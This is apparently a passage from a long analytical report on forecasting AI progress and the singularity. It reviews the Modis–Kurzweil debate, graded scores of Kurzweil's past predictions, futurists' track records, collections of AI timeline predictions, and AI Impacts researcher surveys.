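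Modis also tested the idea that history as a whole is accelerating. He had collected 302 turning points from several timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and Kurzweil based a central graph in his 2005 book on these data. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, so a shorter gap before the next milestone means a greater change.

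He acknowledged that one timeline had come to him without dates, so he supplied them himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third was an assignment a biology professor had posted online. He also pointed out that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could produce the whole pattern without any acceleration.

The exponential curve Modis fitted put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. His S-curve put them in 2033 and 2078. The exponential's dates have clearly failed, but this is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it seems, because Modis's curve is exponential in the number of milestones. Each gap between milestones is a little under half the previous one, so the gaps add up to a finite time and the growth is hyperbolic in calendar years, unlike Kurzweil's. The 2033 forecast is harder to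 score because Modis gave no criteria for what counts as a milestone. Someone who ranks the AI systems of the 2020s with the transistor would say the milestone came about a decade early.

### Kurzweil's reply

*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, contains both Modis's chapter and Kurzweil's reply. Kurzweil said that he had already made the same point about S-curves, and that computing had moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He dismissed most of Modis's examples, such as economic output and population, because they were not information technologies. He also thought transistor counts were the wrong measure, since the exponential growth is in calculations per second per dollar. He believed physics left room for a further improvement of trillions of times, and that stacking circuits in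 three dimensions would come next. Chipmakers now stack memory in the processors that run AI, but this has not restored yearly doubling.

A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential if, for example, a new technology arrives every decade with a ceiling ten times higher than the last. If each technology adds only as much as the last, the total grows in a straight line. Oil, gas and nuclear power all followed coal but did not sustain coal's earlier growth rate. World energy use from all sources rose less than twentyfold between 1900 and 2020, far slower than the doubling every decade that Adams saw in coal. Four successful moves from one computing technology to the next are some evidence that a fifth will succeed, but they don't establish a law.

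Modis (2011) objected that growth slows between one S-curve and the next. In his 2012 chapter, he expected a lull of about twenty years in microchips, with new growth starting around 2030. Individual processors have improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected, but there has been nothing like a twenty-year lull.

Eden and colleagues published a shorter reply by Vinge alongside Kurzweil's. Vinge asked how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. Even if Modis is right that every curve flattens, the singularity could still happen, as long as progress reaches that level first. Neither Modis nor Kurzweil could determine that level from growth data.

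### An S-curve for AI itself

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled AI development as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of interest in the field. They fitted the model to the cumulative number of notable AI systems in each year from 1950 to 2023. The best fit had three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They concluded that AI was developing fastest in about 2024, and that the present wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone made a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore considered a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

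The logistic model fits the total number of systems much better than a single exponential does, even on a score that penalises extra parameters (169 against 444, where lower is better). But Jin and colleagues also tried a formula from research on financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, and it scored 169 too. It was therefore impossible to tell from the total whether growth was about to level off or was heading for a critical date, although the logistic model fitted the separate counts for universities and companies better than the bubble formula did.

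A count of notable systems is also a poor measure of what the systems can do. A system that does the work of a skilled programmer adds as much to the total as one that plays a board game. Jin and colleagues checked their result against the number of AI papers on a preprint server and again found a midpoint around 2024, but the number of papers measures researchers' activity. They put the fastest growth in papers on language in early 2022, but ChatGPT came out that November and set off a rush of new papers.

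Events up to 2026 barely test the forecast as stated. An S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, and by the forecast's figures the yearly number of new systems would be only about 5% below its peak by late 2026. AI systems' abilities, including the length of task they can complete, have kept growing quickly since 2024. This is evidence against a slowdown in capability, but the model does not include capability.

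### The complexity brake

In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection, arguing that hardware trends do not show when the software will exist. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science, which they thought unlikely.

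Allen and Greaves expected research to slow down instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. They concluded in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that a singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming".

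In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. His main answer was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. The design therefore cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves said, and the brain must repeat a smaller number of patterns many times. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but it doesn't show that scientists can work out those instructions quickly, since a short program can be very hard to understand from its behaviour.

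Kurzweil also denied that software had stopped improving. In his reply to Modis, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Software can therefore improve faster than hardware on a well-defined problem, but the example does not measure how fast intelligence improves, because there was no comparable test for it.

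By 2026 AI systems could write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Their makers had trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and then on tasks with checkable answers, without waiting for a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves were wrong about how much brain science such abilities would need, although they had listed building from scratch as a possible route. Kurzweil was wrong about the route, since he had called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". He did better with a secondary prediction in 2001, that people would train neural nets in combination with other methods and have them read the world's literature. But he was somewhat early in expecting machines to understand what they read by the 2010s.

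## Past predictions scored after their dates had passed

Nobody can yet score Kurzweil's date for the singularity, but his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019. Several people have since compared those predictions with what happened, and their scores range from 7% to 94%.

### The competing scores

The highest scores are those Kurzweil gave himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and called 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct gives him a score of 86%.

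Kurzweil had counted differently a few months before. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that early in 2010 he found 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and called 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct. Deciding where one prediction ends and the next begins can by itself change the percentage.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted graders who had no stake in the result. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how he split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers. Each volunteer graded statements in random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Armstrong counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, two years after the predicted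 date. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and the others graded at least ten each, giving 531 grades. Of these, 228 (43%) were true or weakly true and 245 (46%) were false or weakly false.

A separate group of volunteers, on a website called Youtopia, judged the predictions more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's 2013 report of the results, gives their totals as 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and his co-authors trust this group less because nobody randomised the order of the statements it assessed.

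After 2019 ended, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 new volunteers and 105 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* reports considerably worse results. About half of the 3,078 grades were an outright "false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

These percentages are shares of grades, not predictions. If half the volunteers call a statement true and half call it false, it adds equally to both totals, although the group has reached no verdict on it. Averaging the grades for each 2019 statement makes the record look worse, with only three of the 105 averages rounding to "true" and 32 to "false". But disagreement pulls an average towards the middle, so this method makes both clear successes and clear failures look rarer.

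The lowest score comes from a software engineer who graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions in 2022. The engineer found four of 59 correct, or 7%, and seven of 62 after adding some doubtful cases. More than half of the listed predictions were for 2019, and predictions that came true late received no credit.

| Grader | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Graded himself in four categories | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
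| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements for 2009 | Five categories, two years' grace | 43% true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | Predictions for 2009 | Five categories, order not randomised | 30% true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | Five categories | About 24% true or weakly true |
| A software engineer, 2022 | 59 predictions, more than half for 2019 | One grader, every part had to be right | 7% correct |

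### One prediction under two rules

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cables would be disappearing, and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" would communicate by short-range wireless. He later marked this prediction correct. Armstrong called it weakly true in a trial run before he recruited the volunteers, and the software engineer called it false.

A lenient grader would mark Kurzweil's prediction about cables correct because the change was under way in 2009. Shops sold wireless mice, Bluetooth headsets and Wi-Fi printers, and more people were using them each year. Kurzweil points out that he never said cables would have fully disappeared.

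A strict grader would require all five kinds of device to have normally worked without a cable, and would fail the prediction because nearly every desktop display still had one. A grader who scored the devices separately might accept microphones, because of the headsets, reject displays, and find the other three debatable, so the score could be anywhere from one to four out of five.

Strict grading especially penalizes predictions with several parts. If each part has a 43% chance of being right, and the parts are independent, a three-part prediction is right in every part only 8% of the time (0.43³). The parts of a real prediction tend to succeed or fail together, so the true penalty is smaller. Requiring every part to be right could still explain much of the gap between 43% and 7%, and the 2019 predictions and the lack of a grace period could explain much of the rest.

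Rennie noticed that Kurzweil often joined an accurate claim to a doubtful one. For example, Kurzweil correctly predicted that personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes, but in the same sentence he predicted that they would commonly be embedded in rings, earrings and other ornaments. A grader who focuses on the first claim will score the prediction higher than one who also requires the second to be true.

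### How Kurzweil reached 86%

Kurzweil labeled predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two of the deadline. He argued that he had made his predictions for decades rather than single years, and that his critics had said these things were decades or centuries away, or would never happen, not that he was a few years early. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he loses his bet with Kapor, but his prediction will have been much closer than that of someone who expected it in 2300.

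That is a fair answer to the critics but a poor scoring rule, because the events had not happened by 2010 and Kurzweil was counting them as successes based on a new forecast. One of the twelve predictions was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on the desk and counted several computers inside a single device. He expected the total to pass a dozen soon because processors were gaining more cores, and he counted each core as a computer.

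Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. When he reviewed his predictions in late 2010, the fastest machine in the world managed about an eighth of that, and IBM was building one that would reach the target in 2012. A critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil defended it as a few years off. Both descriptions fit, because an eightfold shortfall is three years' growth when computing power doubles every year. How much a three-year delay matters depends on what the forecast is for. Kurzweil has said he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and an inventor who had planned a product around his date would have had to wait.

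Without the twelve predictions he rated "essentially correct", Kurzweil's score would still be 78%, so most of the gap between his score and the volunteers' comes from predictions he called entirely correct. Many of these depend on vague words. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded" in clothing, and he counted music players in shirt pockets and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as examples. He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to make up only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.

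Elsewhere Kurzweil relied on his exact wording. He had predicted that people would use displays built into eyeglasses, and when a critic objected that hardly anyone did, he answered that he had not said such displays would be common. Read that way, the prediction needed only a few users to come true, and military pilots already had displays in their helmets in 1999. Rennie found it hard to reconcile this reliance on exact wording with Kurzweil's complaint that his critics read him too literally.

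Kurzweil gave himself partial credit even for one clear failure. He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. In 2009 they still typed most of it, but he marked the prediction partially correct because good dictation apps had just reached the iPhone.

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested two mistakes that volunteer graders might make, both of which would lower Kurzweil's score. They may misread an unclear prediction as a claim he never meant to make, which is likely to be false because most random claims are. They may also not know that a product he predicted already exists. Nobody has measured either effect, for instance by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again.

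### Dependent predictions and easy ones

The 34 volunteers who graded Kurzweil's 2019 predictions could skip statements, but on five statements everyone who gave a grade chose "false". All five describe realistic virtual reality: telephone calls with three-dimensional images, a simulated sense of touch that fully convinces the user, and what people would do with them. Because one technology failed to arrive, five predictions were wrong. A single trend could also make several predictions correct, since faster chips make for better laptops, phones and supercomputers.

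Predictions that depend on one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If Kurzweil's 172 statements for 2009 were independent, a score of 43% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. If they carried only as much information as 30 independent statements, a number guessed for illustration, the margin would be about 18 points.

Some successes were also very easy. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would remain an issue. Splitting a prediction into parts can also turn a failure into an easy success. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. Local roads were conventional because the intelligent roads had not arrived,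 but Kurzweil still scored one out of two.

One of Kurzweil's impressive successes may have been less surprising when he predicted it. Admirers credit him with foreseeing, in his 1990 book, that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and business. Rennie replies that the French government began giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and that by 1987 people in France were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and talk to strangers. Kurzweil also predicted in the book that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. That prediction had a deadline and an obvious test, and it came true in 1997.

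### Why being right half the time can show skill

Kurzweil's score of 43% can't be judged against the 50% expected from tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions, because he was describing details of a world ten years away, and there are usually far more ways for a detailed description to be wrong than right. In 1999, for example, he wrote that by 2009 wars between nations would be rare and most conflicts would set nations against small bands of terrorists. This was much less obvious before the attacks of September 2001 than after them.

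The Brier score shows how much the assessment of Kurzweil's predictions depends on the comparison. Suppose a well-informed person in 1999 would have given each of his statements a 15% chance, and 43% of them came true. The average scores for three levels of confidence would be as follows (lower is better).

| Probability given to every statement | Average Brier score if 43% come true |
|---|---|
| 15% (the well-informed person) | 0.32 |
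| 43% | 0.25 |
| 86% | 0.43 |

On these figures, Kurzweil knew something that the well-informed person did not, since his statements came true almost three times as often as that person expected. But if he had been 86% sure of each one, he would have scored worse than both that person and someone who gave every statement a 50% chance. The well-informed person's 15% estimate is invented, because nobody asked a group of experts in 1999 how likely the statements were. If experts would have said 40%, Kurzweil's choice of predictions showed hardly any skill.

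Armstrong and colleagues considered the 42% success rate they reported impressive, given how specific the predictions were. They thought less of Kurzweil's review of his own record, which suggested to them that he makes poor use of feedback, and they advised giving more weight to his model of exponential growth in computing than to his personal judgement. They were right to discount his judgement, because a forecaster who finds only three errors in 147 predictions has little reason to change his method, and Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045. It is harder to credit the model with his successes, because growth in computing power is not enough to predict whether people will dictate their letters or wear their computers as earrings.

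Many of the failed predictions came true after their dates. In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that speech recognition and machine translation had matched Kurzweil's descriptions only in the previous few years. The commenter also thought Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware and biology. That pattern has continued. His predictions for 2019 included computers that make their own art and music, and people who form deep relationships with artificial personalities. Both had become familiar by the mid-2020s, but carbon nanotube computers and reliable household robots in every home had not.

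Armstrong's report on the 2019 predictions proposes a way to measure how late Kurzweil's predictions come true. If he is always ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If change happens at half the speed he expects, they should be true by 2039, and his error will grow the further ahead he predicts. His 2005 prediction of a singularity in 2045 would shift to 2055 in the first case and 2085 in the second.

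### Other futurists

Kurzweil's record does not look unusually bad compared with those of other professional futurists. The software engineer who gave him 7% also graded others from a list on Wikipedia, and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the rest had written too vaguely, or about years too far away, for a meaningful score.

For contrast, the engineer looked for people with good records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. The engineer had picked both from memory, which favours people whose successes were memorable. Caplan also tends to bet against other people's extreme claims, which is a good way to win bets, but someone who only bets against dramatic change will not be the first to predict it.

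Holden Karnofsky reached a more favorable view of long-range prediction in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection was that nobody can predict so far ahead. To test it, he asked Arb Research to score predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fame came from their fiction rather than from having predicted well.

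Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and Karnofsky looked at predictions reaching at least thirty years ahead. The scorers also rated the difficulty of predictions from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend).

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting them as wrong | Hardest predictions (4 or 5) right |
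|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He was right about Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's very poor. He concluded that Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke together were perhaps mediocre but not hopeless, even though they had apparently put little effort into their predictions.

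The figures support that conclusion only loosely. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scorers estimated how difficult the predictions had been decades later, when they already knew what had happened. They also gave credit for some very vague material, including a series of questions about computers in professional sport that they marked as clearly right. Even so, Asimov and Clarke did about as well on their hardest predictions as on the rest, which would be surprising if all their successes were truisms.

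*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), an earlier Open Philanthropy review, draws on a study by Richard Albright, who in 2002 asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating high enough to count as accurate. The experts rated the pervasive use of computers in business highly and human hibernation very low.

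Kahn and Wiener, unusually, gave some idea of their confidence. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a great likelihood of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them fairly likely. Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, settled the question using the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener rated these as even bets "give or take a factor of five", a range that reaches up to 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were even more likely.

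If the 1967 forecasters were 90% sure of each forecast and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast a 50% chance. Muehlhauser called this extreme overconfidence. He would not say whether 45% was a good hit rate, because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks it is a separate question whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Readers can likewise take singularity advocates' ideas about what is coming seriously while discounting their certainty.

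### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil's smaller predictions are only indirect evidence about how well people can predict when human-level AI will arrive. For direct evidence, two MIRI researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the online literature for predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single date and looked for patterns.

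The predicted dates had a standard deviation of about 26 years, even excluding those after 2100, and showed no sign of converging. This spread puts a lower bound on the average error, even before the true date is known. If the dates follow a bell curve, two picked at random differ by about 29 years on average. The two forecasters' errors must add up to at least the gap between their dates, so the average error is at least about 15 years. Forecasters who disagree this much cannot all be well informed about the date, though a few may be.

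More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as those still open. *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the same data, suggests that the predicted date may only need to be far enough away for people to forget the prediction. AI Impacts finds only weak evidence that people favour a period of about twenty years, and little evidence that bias is the reason.

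The latest forecast could still be right, despite the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Someone who says "in twenty years" every year will be wrong for decades and then right once. A 2012 forecast in the middle of the cluster gives a date of 2032. The failures of the 1960s are weak evidence about that date because forecasters in 2012 had different machines and methods to go on.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Critics point out that Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and hopes to live indefinitely, would be 81 in 2029. If such wishful thinking were common, older forecasters should tend to give nearer dates, but Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the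 law in the 95 predictions. AI Impacts also thinks this bias has no substantial effect on predictions of human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in 2014, giving standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for the rest. The correction removes a piece of evidence that experts do no better than others, though it does not show that they do better. Sceptics had used that evidence to dismiss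 AI researchers, and advocates had used it to dismiss sceptical professors.

### The missed dates of 1958 to 1970

The most often quoted failed predictions come from the first years of AI research. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true 29 years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear by 2000, but none did.

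The most extreme forecast is from 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. Muehlhauser reviewed early AI forecasts and found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate how extreme it was.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, is also often remembered as bolder than it was. The organisers proposed that ten men spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of them. That was still too hopeful, but it was a much smaller claim than the promise to solve AI in a summer that people often attribute to them.

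Armstrong and colleagues argue that a careful reader in 1955 would have had good reason to believe the organisers of the Dartmouth AI workshop. They included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and several had built working machines. They broke the problem into parts and discussed the difficulties, though an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, later judged some of those difficulties better. The organisers' experience came from tasks like calculation, which people find hard and computers find easy, so they had no feedback on language or vision, where the reverse was true for decades.

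Well-known quotations are also a poor sample of what researchers believed. In 1973 the British computer scientist Donald Michie published a survey of several dozen people working in or near AI. Most of them thought that a machine with adult human intelligence was at least fifty years away, which meant 2022 at the earliest. Armstrong and Sotala's collection does not show how common this view was, because they entered each survey as a single prediction, the median, giving Michie's dozens of respondents the same weight as one person who had given a date to a magazine.

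## Surveys, tournaments and expert panels on AI progress

Michie's survey had an advantage over a collection of quotations because it included people who would never have offered a date unasked. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run a similar but much larger survey four times since 2016. Each time, it has asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences when machines would outdo people.

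### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They assume that no disaster interrupts science, and they judge feasibility rather than adoption. In the summer of 2022, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing by 2060. In October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047.

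*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. Six years after that survey, the forecast had moved only one year earlier, to 2060, but within another fifteen months it had moved to 2047.

AI Impacts ran the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its respondents answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the forecast date had moved to 2042.

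| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make that revision now, so good forecasts shouldn't keep moving in the same direction. If anything, each year that passes without the event should push the predicted date later. The predicted date for machines that beat people at every task has instead moved earlier all three times. A group that reacts too slowly would produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin because one of the three moves was only a single year and the respondents changed from round to round.

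Each respondent gives three estimates, such as a 10% chance within ten years, 50% within twenty-five and 90% within sixty. To get the survey's dates, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's estimates, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The resulting date may also match no respondent's view. If half the respondents put the chance by 2047 at 90% and the other half at 10%, the average is 50%, so the reported date is 2047.

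Researchers' forecasts changed much less for specific tasks than for the general question. Between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues repeated questions about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. The expected dates became one year earlier on average, though for 11 of the tasks they became later. This is partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left little room for a thirteen-year shift. The excitement of 2023 may also have affected answers to the vague question more than answers to the precise ones.

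Grace and colleagues also asked about Good's loop, because machines that beat people at every task would not by themselves amount to a singularity. They described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technical progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. Chalmers similarly allowed decades for this step.

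### Who answers

In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a rate of about 10%. After the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is a better check than anyone ran on the surveys Bostrom used, but it can't detect whether respondents and non-respondents of the same age, country and seniority hold different opinions.

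At least one well-known researcher declined to take the 2023 survey because of his opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and objected that many took the perspective of people who fear AI will destroy humanity. His complaint was mostly about the questions on harm. In 2024 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named such a risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a person may give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

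The sample also leaves out many of the researchers closest to the newest systems, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through conferences and a journal where the leading AI companies now publish less. People inside those companies seem to expect faster progress. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed staff at Anthropic, where they work, and American adults. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff may know more because they use unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company.

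More recently, in October 2026, the website Cybernews conducted a small poll of 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These percentages imply that at least 19 respondents said both that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years and that it required a breakthrough, so they either expect a breakthrough very soon or did not compare their replies.

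### Two questions about nearly the same event

The last column of the survey table comes from a different question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast date for full automation has always been more than fifty years later than the date for machines that beat people at every task, and in 2022 it was 104 years later. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation.

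The survey's definition of full automation, like its first question, asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This rules out explaining the gap by the decades companies take to replace equipment and staff, although Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

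Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought hard about which job would be hardest to automate may well give a later date than someone who has considered "every task" in the abstract.

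Respondents give different dates depending on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents when high-level machine intelligence would reach fixed probabilities ("when will there be a 50% chance?") and asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

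This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, because both rounds used both forms of the question and the change was statistically significant among people who answered in years. Comparing rounds is therefore safer than relying on any one date. The survey that gives 2047 as the date AI researchers expect also gives 2040, 2057 and 2116 under different wordings.

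In a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, and extended that rate forward. If an area had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, for example, the remaining 60% would take another fifteen. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 from asking directly and 93 from asking about occupations. This method assumes a constant rate of progress, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

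### The tournament of 2022

Nobody can yet score a forecast that names a date like 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, included questions that could be scored sooner. Its 172 questions ranged from benchmark scores two years ahead to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Some of the 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments.

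Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling their estimates. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because they wanted to know whether the two groups could convince each other. The groups mostly failed to do so, and after four months the median expert on AI still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

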